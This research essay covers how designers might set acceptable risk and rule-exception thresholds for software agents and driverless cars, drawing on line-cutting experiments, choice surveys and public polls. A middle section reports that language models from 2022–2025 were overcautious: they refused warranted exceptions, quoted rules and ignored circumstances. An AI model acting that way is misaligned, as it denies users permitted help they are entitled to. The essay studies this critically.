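Software agents have rules, such as a spending limit or an instruction not to share a customer's details. Following a rule when an exception is warranted can be as unwelcome as braking gently for a child in the road. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) used the rule against cutting in line to study when people think an exception is warranted.

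Of the 407 people recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, 301 passed an attention check, and only their answers were kept. Each participant imagined standing in line at a deli, at a bathroom or at airport security, and read about people who wanted to go straight to the front. The study used 25 reasons for cutting in line. At the deli, for example, one customer had dropped a spoon, another wanted a second soda, and a third was diabetic and urgently needed sugar. Participants said yes or no to each request. They also estimated how much better or worse off the cutter and the people in line would be, and what would happen if everyone in that situation cut in.

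The share of people who excused the cutter varied widely between scenarios, which a flat ban on cutting can't explain. The deli results also contradict a slightly more flexible rule the researchers considered, under which people may go to the front as long as they don't want what the line is for. The diabetic customer wanted to buy food, like everyone else in line, but received more support than anyone else at the deli. A customer with a series of questions about next week's catering order wasn't there to buy anything that day, but received much less support.

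Participants' verdicts correlated more strongly with the answer to "what if everyone did this?" than with any other estimate. Awad and colleagues call this way of thinking universalization. It helps explain why people excuse the diabetic customer but not someone who just wants a sandwich. Few customers urgently need sugar, so the line still works if they all go first, but there would be no line if everyone who wanted a sandwich did the same.

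Participants' estimates of the burden on the people waiting also predicted their verdicts, but their estimates of the benefit to the cutter did not. Awad and colleagues infer that participants were generally thinking only of the burden on others. That is hard to reconcile with participants' sympathy for the diabetic customer. Their estimates of the cutter's benefit did not vary reliably with the reason for cutting, so the question apparently did not capture the difference between needing sugar and wanting a soda. Need may therefore still affect people's judgments.

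The correlations don't prove that people reach a verdict by weighing consequences, either. Someone who already approves of the cutter might estimate that the harm is small for that reason. Half of the participants gave their estimates first and half gave their verdicts first, and the order made no significant difference. Awad and colleagues suggest that people had already considered the consequences before anyone asked, but the result would be the same if they had decided on other grounds.

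In the journal version, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2024) predicted each person's verdicts from the place, the reason and that person's own estimates. Their best model was right 79% of the time, the same as a standard machine-learning method. A designer who used it, knowing how harmful someone thinks a breach would be, would still mispredict about one verdict in five.

*When to Make Exceptions* by Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) combined this research with studies of two other rules: a ban on damaging a neighbor's property, and an invented ban on cannonballing into a summer camp's pool (jumping in with a big splash). The table shows how many people in the United States approved of breaking the rule in six cases.

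| Rule | Situation | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| No cutting in line | A diabetic customer urgently needs sugar | 88% |
| No cutting in line | A traveller's flight leaves in three hours | 5% |
| No damaging property | A stranger offers Hank $100 to break all his neighbor's windows | 3% |
| No damaging property | A stranger will kill Hank's son unless Hank paints over a mural by the neighbor's daughter | 87% |
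| No cannonballing, because splashes ruin the children's art | A small child makes little noise but a big splash | 32% |
| No cannonballing, because noise distracts the children | A bee is attacking a child who needs to jump in quickly | 70% |

In the cannonball cases, the rule's purpose matters, so a quiet jump is no excuse when the rule exists to prevent splashing. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes an experiment that separates a rule's purpose from its wording more clearly. A household bans shoes to keep the floor clean. A visitor in brand-new shoes breaks the rule as worded but leaves the floor clean, while a barefoot visitor with filthy feet obeys the wording but dirties the floor. A software agent that follows only the wording will get both cases wrong.

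However, purpose doesn't settle every case. A child who jumps to escape a bee may still make a distracting noise, but most people excuse the jump because the child's need is more urgent.

### Language models and exceptions

Jin and colleagues used 148 such cases to test whether language models from 2022 could predict the majority's verdict. Their main measure was the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and reflects both missed and mistaken exceptions. Random guessing scored 49, and InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, scored 54. When InstructGPT was wrong, it had almost always rejected an exception that most people would have allowed. When asked to explain its answers, it usually quoted the rule and ignored the circumstances. In one case, it upheld the cannonballing ban even though there was no art class that day to disturb.

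The researchers then had the model work through the rule's purpose and who would gain or lose before giving a verdict. This raised the score to 64. The model's accuracy was 66%, only five percentage points better than always answering no.

Models were still too strict three years later. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025) compared Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI models with 303 people across 60 combinations of scenario and severity. In the vast majority of these combinations, the models refused to make an exception significantly more often than people did. People were more lenient when the breach was milder.

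More recent models have largely overcome this problem, at least where a profession has written its exceptions down. In *ContextAdapt*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026) tested 12 models on honesty, confidentiality and respect for people's own choices in medicine, law, finance and national security. For example, an exception in British medical guidance lets a doctor withhold information if disclosing it would seriously harm the patient. On average, the models' recommended actions scored 95.9% for agreement with professional standards. The models varied much more in how often they cited the relevant standard, from 25.6% of the time for one model to 76.9% for another.

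Three of the 12 language models also scored the answers, although the answers weren't labelled with the model that had written them. More importantly, the test measures agreement with professional codes, most of them British, American or international, so a model could follow those codes perfectly and still be wrong about what the public would accept.

Language models are also a poor substitute for asking people. *Evidence of conceptual mastery* cites earlier research that found models' verdicts on rules correlate very highly with people's but vary less from one answer to the next. If a model gives the majority's answer every time, a designer can't tell whether 55% or 95% of people agree with that answer, and so can't use the model to set a threshold.

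### What makes a situation an emergency

An emergency can be defined as a situation in which the car can't avoid harm without exceeding the limits passengers accept on an ordinary trip. Any other situation is routine. Suppose the ordinary limit on braking is 2.5 m/s² and a pedestrian appears two seconds ahead. By the formula for required braking, a car at 50 km/h needs 3.5 m/s², which makes this an emergency, while a car at 30 km/h needs only 2.1 m/s², which keeps it routine. The boundary depends on the car's speed and on how many passengers must find the ordinary limit acceptable. Stange's passengers would probably have drawn it elsewhere, since they wanted braking to begin about three seconds ahead at either speed.

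The time available varies continuously, and it affects judgments about rules as well as braking. At the airport, people accepted a flight leaving in 20 minutes as an excuse most often and a flight leaving in three hours least often. Missing either flight would be the same loss, so the difference in support must come from the time left.

Urgency and surprise are harder to separate on the road. When Carlowitz and colleagues made the pedestrian visible for a shorter time, they made the stop both more urgent and less expected. An experimenter could separate the two by telling some passengers in advance that somebody was about to step out. If the warned passengers accepted hard braking as readily as the others, surprise would matter little in itself. The distinction matters in practice because a car's sensors may detect a pedestrian whom the passenger can't see. The car can then brake early and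 gently, but the passenger will feel it slow down for no visible reason.

Whether a situation counts as an emergency depends on the stakes as well as on surprise and lack of time. A plastic bag that blows into the road is sudden and close, but nobody wants a car to brake hard for it. At the deli, a customer who was extremely hungry after fasting for 24 hours received much less support than the diabetic customer, whose health was at risk. The threat to Hank's son had a similar effect on judgments about property, although the two cases in the table also differ in the damage Hank would do.

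The fourth feature is whose safety is at issue, and the evidence for it is the weakest. Passengers accepted harder braking for a pedestrian who appeared late, and people judging the lines considered the burden on those waiting. But none of these experiments changed who was in danger while keeping the danger, timing and surprise the same, so they can't show whether a passenger would accept more discomfort to protect a child on the road than to protect another passenger.

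These features can occur in different combinations, so a single "emergency" setting would treat very different situations alike. Each person's acceptance might still change suddenly at some level of urgency. Suppose one passenger accepts hard braking only when a pedestrian appears less than two seconds ahead, another at less than three seconds, and a third at less than four. The share who accept it would rise in steps from none to all as the time got shorter, and with enough passengers the steps would look like a smooth curve. The gradual changes in the line-cutting study could have arisen in the same way, because each participant could answer only yes or no. A designer who sets one limit for everyone needs only the combined curve. For a car or software agent that adapts to its user, it would matter whether that user's acceptance changes suddenly or gradually, and finding out would require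 testing the same person at many levels of urgency.

Written rules often set a threshold even if people's judgments change gradually. The exception for doctors applies only above a certain level of harm, and below that level, higher stakes are not supposed to change the answer. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi tested this by raising the stakes in some scenarios while staying on the same side of the boundary in the professional rules. The models' behavior still differed by 10.3 percentage points on average between low and high stakes. That difference is a mistake under the professional rules, but some sensitivity to degree would be expected by the standard of the 303 people, who became more lenient as the breach became milder.

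A fixed boundary lets passengers and regulators predict what a system will do and check whether it did so, but it treats nearly identical situations differently if they fall on opposite sides of the line. A car that switched from 2.5 to 8 m/s² when a pedestrian appeared 2.8 seconds ahead would brake far harder than necessary, and the driver behind would have little time to react. Raising the braking limit gradually as the required deceleration increases would avoid this.

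One software update can give every driverless car in a fleet the same exception, so "what if everyone did this?" becomes a practical question. A driver who brakes hard for a cat is making a single decision that affects the cars behind at that moment, but a company that programs its cars to do so has to consider every cat they will meet and everyone who will be following.

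## Asking people directly: surveys, trade-offs and choice experiments

A company that programs one braking rule into a whole fleet of cars needs to know how many people would accept it, but it can't stage thousands of near-collisions to find out. Surveys let researchers ask about rare and dangerous situations cheaply and safely, but most people have to imagine the situation before they can answer. According to Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026), 93% of US adults had never ridden in one as of February. Survey answers may therefore depend heavily on what the question tells people about the situation, the alternatives and the price of extra safety.

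### From ratings and choices to thresholds

Rating scales are the simplest method. A researcher describes a behavior at several strengths, and people rate each one on a scale that might run from "never accept" to "fully accept". The acceptance function A is the share of people who accept each strength, meaning they rate it above a chosen point.

A general risk rating doesn't show which risk a person has in mind or what they would give up to avoid it. Two people may both consider AI dangerous in court, but one may be worried about wrongful convictions and the other about a lack of empathy. Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* that general ratings "merely scratch the surface" for this reason, so they asked 488 Germans to name specific risks and benefits and explain how they weighed them.

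The other common methods make people choose between options. In a multiple price list, each line offers a safer and a riskier option, and the riskier one improves from line to line. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a well-known list by the economists Holt and Laury, in which option A pays $2.00 or $1.60 and option B pays $3.85 or $0.10. The table shows six of its ten lines.

| Line | Chance of the higher payoff | Average payoff of A | Average payoff of B |
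|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $1.64 | $0.48 |
| 4 | 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 |
| 5 | 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 |
| 6 | 60% | $1.84 | $2.35 |
| 7 | 70% | $1.88 | $2.73 |
| 10 | 100% | $2.00 | $3.85 |

Someone who cares only about the average payoff will choose A on the first four lines and B after that. Someone who still chooses A on line 6 gives up 51 cents on average to avoid the chance of ending up with a dime. Between 56% and 81% of Holt and Laury's participants were risk averse, depending on the condition.

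A software agent that books flights could use a similar list. One of Clatterbuck's examples is a choice between a trip that takes 14 or 16 hours and one that takes 8 or 20, with a 40% chance of the shorter time in each case. Both average 15.2 hours, so a traveller who picks the first prefers predictability. The agent could then vary the odds until the traveller switched.

Long lists are tiring, and the order of the lines can influence where people switch. Random lottery pairs avoid this by presenting one randomly selected choice at a time. Each choice is easy, but one answer isn't enough to measure how cautious a person is, so researchers estimate it from many answers with a statistical model. With ordered lotteries, people make only one choice from a ranked menu. In one version, they imagine winning €100,000 and decide how much to put into an investment that is equally likely to double or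 halve in two years. Each euro invested becomes €1.25 on average, so anyone who holds money back shows some aversion to risk.

Discrete choice experiments cover several features at once. A participant might compare two cars that differ in braking rate, trip time and the chance of a rear-end collision, choose one, then do the same with other pairs. Researchers fit a statistical model to the choices to estimate how much weight people give each feature. Medical researchers use these weights to calculate the maximum acceptable risk, which is the highest risk of a side effect that people would take in return for a given benefit.

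Fairchild, Reed and Gonzalez (2022), in *Method for Calculating the Simultaneous Maximum Acceptable Risk Threshold (SMART)*, warn that such limits can mislead when researchers calculate them one risk at a time, because patients must accept all the risks of a treatment together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that passengers value a car's ability to brake hard at 6 points. Each percentage point of rear-end collision risk subtracts 2 points, and each percentage point of whiplash risk subtracts 3. Passengers would accept either a 3% risk of a rear-end collision or a 2% risk of whiplash, but both together would subtract 12 points, twice the value of the benefit. A 1.5% collision risk combined with a 1% whiplash risk would be just acceptable.

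The threshold technique measures each person's limit more directly by worsening a risk until the person refuses it. In *Acceptable risks of treatments to prevent rheumatoid arthritis among first-degree relatives*, participants imagined having joint pain and a 60% chance of developing the disease within two years. A year of treatment would reduce this chance to 20% but carry three risks. The researchers raised or lowered one risk, keeping the other two fixed, until the participant's choice changed.

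A researcher could describe a car braking system that greatly reduces the chance of hitting a pedestrian but adds a 1% chance of a rear-end collision, then raise that risk step by step. If a passenger still wants the system at 4% but refuses it at 8%, their limit is somewhere in between. Repeating this with many people shows how their limits vary, so a designer can find the level that 80% of them accept. However, the starting value may influence the answers, and varying one risk at a time brings back the problem that Fairchild and colleagues describe.

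The technique can also measure how much risk people will accept for a convenience. *Risk thresholds for patients to switch between daily tablets and biweekly infusions* describes a survey that first asked liver cancer patients to choose between tablets and an infusion that were equally safe and effective. Later questions varied the risks of seven side effects, one at a time. The same approach could show how much extra danger to a pedestrian a passenger would tolerate for a smoother ride, although the pedestrian might object to that trade-off.

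### One braking limit for two situations

An example with invented numbers shows why a survey has to specify the context. Suppose that passengers' choices fit this model, where p is the share who accept braking at a m/s²:

log [p / (1 − p)] = 5 − 2a + 3E

E is 1 in an emergency and 0 on a routine trip. The left-hand side is the log-odds of acceptance. It is zero when half of the passengers accept the braking and about 1.39 when 80% do, because the odds are then 4 to 1. Solving for a gives

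a = (5 + 3E − log-odds) / 2

| Share who accept | Routine threshold | Emergency threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 m/s² | 4.0 m/s² |
| 80% | 1.8 m/s² | 3.3 m/s² |

The emergency raises both thresholds by 1.5 m/s², because it adds 3 to the log-odds of acceptance and each additional m/s² of braking subtracts 2. In real data, braking might affect acceptance differently in the two situations, and the gap between their thresholds would then depend on the share of people chosen to define them.

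Suppose that half of the questions described routine stops and half described emergencies, but the analyst ignored the difference. Acceptance across all the answers would be 50% at 3.25 m/s², but 18% of passengers would accept that rate on a routine trip and 82% in an emergency.

The compromise would be too harsh for ordinary stops and too gentle for urgent ones. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 30 metres to stop at the compromise rate of 3.25 m/s², but 24 metres at 4.0 m/s². If a pedestrian stepped out 25 metres ahead, a car braking at the compromise rate would hit them at about 20 km/h.

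The single number also depends on how many questions describe each situation. If nine out of ten had described routine stops, the combined 50% threshold would have been about 2.6 m/s², even with the same preferences. Leaving the situation out of the questions is worse, because each participant will imagine one and the analyst won't know which.

To capture people's objections to braking too gently for a pedestrian, the model would need another term for whether the car stops in time.

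### Matching a software agent to its user

A software agent can be a proxy that copies its user's attitude to risk, or an off-the-shelf tool. According to Clatterbuck and colleagues, which it should be depends partly on why people care about risk. Suppose a cautious saver discovers that an adviser secretly gambled with her pension and won. She has lost nothing if she was cautious only to protect her money, but the adviser has wronged her if she also minds having her savings put at risk. A proxy makes more sense for people who mind the risk itself, and for agents that represent their users to others, such as by writing emails in their name. But people don't expect doctors to order every test an anxious patient wants, and a car shouldn't copy a driver who likes to go 30 mph over the speed limit.

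A proxy also needs good data about its user. Clatterbuck and colleagues don't give the methods a numbered ranking, but they clearly favor some over others:

- Records of a user's real choices are the most faithful evidence where they exist, although they may omit the options the user rejected.
- Questions about a person's general willingness to take risks are quick and fairly reliable, whereas memories of particular decisions are often inaccurate.
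- Data about whole populations can provide a default setting, but using someone's sex or height to adjust it amounts to stereotyping.
- Hypothetical choice experiments, including price lists and lotteries, are the methods they advise against.

One objection to these experiments is hypothetical bias, the gap between imagined and real choices. Another is that different methods give different results. People are more cautious when selling a lottery ticket than when buying one, and they respond differently when choosing between gambles than when putting a price on them. In a review, Holt and Laury found that even the order of participants from most to least cautious changed with the method. A designer could correct for a method that made everyone look slightly too cautious, but no adjustment to the scale will help if Nate appears bolder than Kate on a price list and more cautious than her in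 a pricing task.

Wording can also reverse a majority. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs for an epidemic expected to kill 600. When the descriptions gave the number of lives saved, 72% preferred saving 200 people for certain over a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the descriptions gave the same outcomes as numbers of deaths, 78% preferred the gamble.

Clatterbuck and colleagues propose starting with a single question about willingness to take risks, from 0 (completely unwilling) to 10 (completely willing), and assigning each user to one of five broad classes. They illustrate the classes with a travel agent's advice on when to arrive for an international flight.

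| Answer | Class | Arrival before the flight |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Extreme risk aversion | 6 hours |
| 2–3 | Additional risk aversion | 4 hours |
| 4–6 | Default | 3 hours |
| 7–8 | Additional risk love | 2 hours |
| 9–10 | Extreme risk love | 1 hour |

The agent could then adjust to the user's feedback and behavior, but it would apply what it learned only to the same area of life. If it learned that someone likes tight travel connections, it wouldn't take more risks with that person's savings.

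The main evidence for this proposal is a representative survey of about 22,000 Germans by Dohmen and colleagues. Answers to the general question predicted risk-taking in experiments with real money, and a single underlying trait explained about 60% of the variation in people's attitudes. But attitudes in different areas, such as driving and finance, correlated at only about 0.5, so a person's attitude in one area explains only about a quarter of the variation in another. Holt and Laury's review, however, found little evidence that choices in experiments explain the risks people report taking in daily life.

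The broad classes seem a reasonable starting point for dinners and flights, where the user bears most of the consequences. Nobody has yet shown that a person who answers 7 wants to arrive two hours early, and Clatterbuck and colleagues call for more research on the scheme.

### How safe a driverless car must be

Risk surveys about driverless cars usually concern the technology as a whole. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, asked people in South Korea and China how many casualties they would accept. They randomly assigned participants to a version about human drivers or one about driverless cars, and analyzed 549 responses from South Korea and 499 from China. The Chinese data came from an earlier survey, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*

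Participants rated risks such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, choosing from "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" and "fully accept". For deaths, the risks ranged from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million. The researchers counted the last two answers as acceptance and fitted a line to the share who accepted each frequency f:

share who accept = α − β log₁₀ f

They could then calculate the frequency that a given share of people would accept. Dividing the frequency accepted for human drivers by the one accepted for driverless cars gives how many times safer driverless cars must be. The table shows the average of this ratio across shares from 30% to 80%.

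| Harm | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Injury | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Death | 5.5 | 4.7 |

Liu and colleagues summarize the results for deaths as showing that people demand driverless cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, which means 75% to 80% fewer deaths.

The absolute limits were much stricter. Half of the South Korean participants accepted one death a year per 100,000 people from human drivers, and about one per 450,000 from driverless cars. South Korea's actual rate was 8.5 per 100,000. In China, the actual rate was about 90 times what half of the participants accepted from human drivers and 376 times what they accepted from driverless cars.

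Most of these people presumably still used the roads. Liu and colleagues argue that people tolerate traffic deaths because they need to travel, even though they don't consider the number acceptable. That is plausible, but it means the limit people stated is closer to an aspiration than a level at which they would give up cars.

The researchers also acknowledge that people struggle with very small numbers, and this can distort the ratio as well as the absolute limits. Suppose, with invented figures, that acceptance falls by 20 percentage points for each tenfold increase in risk, and that acceptance of driverless cars is 13 points lower at every level of risk. Driverless cars would then have to be 10^(13/20), or about 4.5, times as safe to be equally accepted. If participants distinguished less clearly between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, so that acceptance fell by only 10 points per tenfold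 increase, the same 13-point gap would mean that driverless cars had to be about 20 times as safe.

The ratio has some support, because both groups had the same difficulty with small numbers and similar results appeared in two countries. Liu and colleagues also tested it without tiny probabilities. They told 120 South Koreans that a self-driving taxi was five times as safe as the average human driver, and compared their answers with those of people who had rated a human-driven taxi of average safety. Acceptance of the risk was almost identical, at 4.61 and 4.62 on a ten-point scale. In an earlier experiment, a self-driving taxi of average safety had scored lower than a human-driven one. This supports the idea that extra safety can offset people's reluctance, but a taxi two or three times as safe might have been enough, and the team didn't test one.

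Discomfort and acceptability differed here too. The safer taxi still aroused more fear and dread than the human-driven one, with average scores of 5.36 and 3.51. In the earlier experiments, lower trust statistically explained people's lower acceptance of the risk, while fear helped explain their reluctance to ride.

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked Americans for the minimum level of safety they would accept. In their first study, 1,745 people set a slider between 0% (as many accidents as the average human driver) and 100% (no accidents). Half answered about a self-driving car and half about a human driver for a ride-sharing company. Only 11% said they would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than average.

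Participants also estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and the median answer was 66%. Those who rated their own driving more highly required a self-driving car to be safer, and this self-rating predicted the required level of safety better than age or sex did. People were also less willing to accept a self-driving car than a human driver when both were 75% or 90% safer than average.

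Careful drivers can reasonably want a car at least as safe as they are. Most drivers could be safer than average, because a minority of drunk or reckless drivers raises the average accident rate. But they can't typically be so much safer that two-thirds of accidents would disappear if everyone drove like them. The scale in the first study didn't let anyone claim to be worse than average, so a repeat of the study used percentile ranks. People who considered themselves better drivers again demanded safer cars.

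The slider may also have shaped the answers. It had labels at 0%, 50% and 100%, and the instructions gave examples at 10%, 50% and 100%. Someone with no clear limit in mind could have settled near one of these numbers. The scale also compresses large differences, because moving from 80% to 90% safer halves the remaining accidents, just as moving from 0% to 50% does. Giving randomly chosen groups different numbers would show how much the labels matter.

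The latest polls show that people are still reluctant to use driverless cars. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a US poll from May, 61% picked a car driven by an average person and 11% a driverless one. In an April 2026 poll by Opinium, 71% of UK adults preferred a taxi with a human driver and 8% a driverless one. Neither result shows how safe driverless cars would have to be to change people's minds, and for some people no level of safety may be enough. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that most Londoners were uncomfortable with self-driving cars, even though Londoners tended to believe these cars would one day be as safe as those with human drivers.

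These questions also leave out most of what people need to know to choose. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) points out that researchers usually ask how risky people find automated cars and seldom how risky they find the human drivers around them. Someone may reject a driverless taxi if the alternative is a ride with a careful friend, but choose it if the alternative is a ride with a tired stranger.

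Comfort with AI also depends on the task. Autonomous Vehicle International describes a European study in which 42% to 53% of people were comfortable with assistance such as lane-keeping, but far fewer were comfortable with the AI taking over the driving or making decisions in an emergency. People may accept hard braking in an emergency, as passengers did on the test track, but dislike the idea of a machine deciding to do it. A question about "emergency decisions" can't separate these two reactions.

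### Accepting a risk of catastrophe

Surveys about AI in general face the same difficulties, with much higher stakes. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports results from the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA) 2025, which polled 933 Australians. Of these, 94% expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Eighty percent supported delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported a 50-year delay. Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.

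Noetel's article summarizes the questions without giving their exact wording, as does the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026), which dates the technical report to November 26, 2025. The wording matters most for the aviation result. Flying is a familiar example of safety, so people can easily agree that AI should be as safe, but respondents may not have had any particular probability in mind.

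Noetel puts the risk of death at 1 in 30 million per flight. AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight, so a regulator would have to decide whether the standard applied to each use, each year or the whole century. The article's claim that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier seems to compare average deaths per year. Aviation causes about 150, and 4,000 times that is 600,000, roughly the toll of the five airliner crashes a day that Noetel asks readers to imagine. But daily crashes and a small chance of one enormous disaster can have the same average toll without being equally acceptable, just as hardly anyone is indifferent between Clatterbuck's two coin tosses.

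The survey's results suggest that the aviation standard isn't a fixed limit. If everyone answered both questions, at least 44% of respondents wanted AI to be as safe as flying but didn't refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe when the benefits were large. One percent is 300,000 times 1 in 30 million, but the two probabilities describe different things, so these people weren't necessarily contradicting themselves. They may have been willing to tolerate more risk in return for the benefits.

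That is a reason to give more weight to the questions about delay and benefits. In the comments on *Australians are concerned about AI risks*, which presents an earlier SARA survey, one of the survey's authors said they didn't know whether more prominent trade-offs would have changed the answers. The 2025 questions did state a trade-off. Support for delay fell from 80% at ten years to a smaller majority at 50 years, so at least some people took the length of the delay into account.

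It's harder to know whether respondents took the probabilities into account. Researchers could test this by asking randomly chosen groups about different figures, such as a ten-year delay that cuts the risk from 5% to 4%, or from 0.05% to 0.005%. If support barely changed from 80%, it would reflect a general wish for caution, and the particular numbers would mean little.

Noetel's broader argument doesn't depend on the comparison with flying. Expert forecasters estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2% and 12%. Half of the respondents refused a 1% risk even for very large benefits, so the lowest estimate is already too high for them. But the other half is too large a group to ignore, and a survey can't determine whose view should prevail when a catastrophe would affect everyone.

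Even simple questions about AI can produce very different figures. Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) found that 64% of Australians thought the risks outweighed the benefits, while Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) found that 46% did. In the Lowy poll, 98% of respondents chose one of the two opposing answers. A neutral option in the Safe AI Campaign survey could explain much of the difference, as could its sample or earlier questions.

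### From survey answers to safety standards

Some engineers already use such figures. *Derivation of harmonised high-level safety requirements for self-driving cars using railway experience* cites the demand for cars four to five times as safe when discussing what society requires. It then uses European railway standards to derive limits on how often parts of a driverless car may fail.

Strict standards for driverless cars can lead to more deaths if they keep safer cars off the road. RAND researchers Kalra and Groves estimated in 2017 that allowing driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years, compared with waiting until they were nearly perfect. The cars would start preventing deaths sooner and improve faster with experience on real roads. *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (Slotkin,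 2026) likewise argues that people's inflated view of their own driving is slowing adoption of cars that could save tens of thousands of lives a year.

Liu and colleagues reply that the benefits depend on people using the cars. A self-driving fleet that was only slightly safer than human drivers would still cause many crashes, and people judge those crashes more harshly than ones caused by humans. A backlash could then delay adoption longer than a stricter standard would have. Their survey found that people are reluctant to use the cars, but it can't show how many would stop riding after a crash.

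However, they do not recommend making their figure a legal requirement, because this could prevent the cars from gaining the experience they need to become that safe. They consider the acceptable level of risk a political matter and suggest that a compromise may be necessary. Public deliberation, in which people hear evidence and discuss it before answering, could test whether they still demand that level of safety once the consequences of waiting for it have been explained.

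An overall ratio also doesn't show who benefits from the extra safety. In an invented example, human drivers kill 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians a year in a city, while driverless cars covering the same distance would kill no occupants but still kill 20 pedestrians. The driverless cars would be five times as safe overall and would meet the demand from the survey, but would be no safer for pedestrians.

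## Observing what people do, and when it contradicts what they say

Most of the South Koreans in Liu's survey presumably travel on roads far deadlier than they said they would accept, so their behavior suggests a higher tolerance for risk than their answers do. Since 1969, when the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to work out acceptable risk without asking people about it, researchers have disagreed about which kind of evidence to believe.

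### What society tolerates and what people endorse

Starr used revealed preferences to estimate what risks people accept. As Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein explain in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, he assumed that society arrives by trial and error at an "essentially optimum" balance between the risks and benefits of each activity. If that is true, statistics on deaths and benefits show what people accept. Comparing several industries and activities, he concluded that acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk from an activity twice as beneficial. He also concluded that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary hazards, such as food preservatives, that provide the same benefit.

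Starr's assumption that society has already reached an optimal balance of risk and benefit is hard to defend. A high death rate can persist because people don't know about it, have no safer alternative or lack the power to change it. For example, people in a town without sidewalks may walk along the road because they have no other route, but Starr's reasoning would treat this as evidence that they accept the danger.

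In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues instead asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands to judge 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, surgery and nuclear power. Some rated the benefits to society and others rated the risk of death. Everyone then said whether each risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer the activity would have to be. The researchers defined a risk as acceptable when the drawbacks of making the activity safer would outweigh the benefits.

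This method relies on people being able to turn such a judgment into a number. The instructions described the task as "difficult, if not impossible", but compared it to voting on laws about handguns or highway safety, which people also do without all the facts.

Slovic and colleagues report that people in studies of this kind consider the current risk of most activities too high, which contradicts Starr's view that current risk levels are optimal. The answers do support his claim that people tolerate more risk from more beneficial activities. However, whether a risk is voluntary is only one influence on what people accept. They also care about how familiar and controllable it is, how fairly it is distributed, and whether it could kill many people at once.

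Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study with 83 US residents recruited online in 2013. The ranking of the 30 risks had barely changed. On a scale where the least risky activity scored 10, nuclear power averaged 64 and motor vehicles 50, although cars kill and injure far more people. Dread influenced the answers more than in 1978 and was more closely tied to risks that people can't control or didn't choose. A driverless car takes control away from its passengers, so they may object to a risk they would have accepted at the wheel, and death rates from ordinary driving can't reveal that objection.

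Starr measured the risks people put up with, and Fischhoff and colleagues the risks people would endorse. A designer who took a risk threshold from accident statistics would therefore be treating the current dangers of the road as the standard, including those pedestrians never agreed to.

### Why a car shouldn't copy its user

Individual habits seem to be better evidence than national statistics, because drivers decide for themselves how fast to corner and how closely to follow. Some researchers have so far as a result built algorithms that learn a driving style from the user's own driving. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (2018), Basu, Yang and colleagues tested whether users want this.

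Fifteen students drove a 9.6-mile course in a simulator that had a steering wheel and pedals but did not move. At a later session, they rode as passengers through some of the same traffic situations in four driving styles: their own, a defensive one, an aggressive one and another participant's. The researchers didn't tell the students that their own style was included, and they changed the scenery and smoothed the steering to disguise it. They used features such as following distance, braking distance and speed in turns to score how defensive each style was.

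Overall, participants preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own, but most of them didn't realize it. In each situation, 80% to 93% preferred the style they believed was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% failed to identify the style that actually was. How defensive their preferred style was correlated at 0.86 with how defensive they believed their own style was, but that belief correlated at only 0.40 with their actual style.

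Letting these people ride in several driving styles and rate each one revealed that a car trained on recordings of their own driving would have been too aggressive for them. Asking whether they wanted a car that drove like them would not have revealed this, because many would have said yes, believing they drove more gently than they did.

Preferences also depended on the situation. The difference between preferred and actual style was significant in only two of the four test situations: passing a slow car while another vehicle approached fast in the next lane, and stopping at a light and then turning left. When a car ahead slowed and forced a lane change, participants on average preferred a style less defensive than their own. One participant, unknowingly watching their own driving, said the car had left "a lot of room, more than I would have probably."

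The styles on offer may explain part of that reversal. In this situation, several participants had driven more defensively than even the defensive car, so if they rejected their own style, they had to pick a more aggressive one. Basu and colleagues point out that they found only the best of the styles they offered, and people might have preferred a different one. The study also tested only 15 students, without physical motion, so it can't show how much more gently than its user a car should drive.

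*Do Passengers Want Self-driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* (Galoustian, 2021) describes a larger survey with similar results. Researchers at Florida Atlantic University asked 352 people the same questions about their own driving and about how a self-driving car should behave. Most wanted the car to drive less aggressively than they said they did, but people who trusted AI and self-driving cars wanted it to drive like them. The researchers had only people's descriptions of their own driving, which the simulator study suggests are often wrong, so the trusting respondents may have wanted a car that drives the way they think they drive, not the way they actually do.

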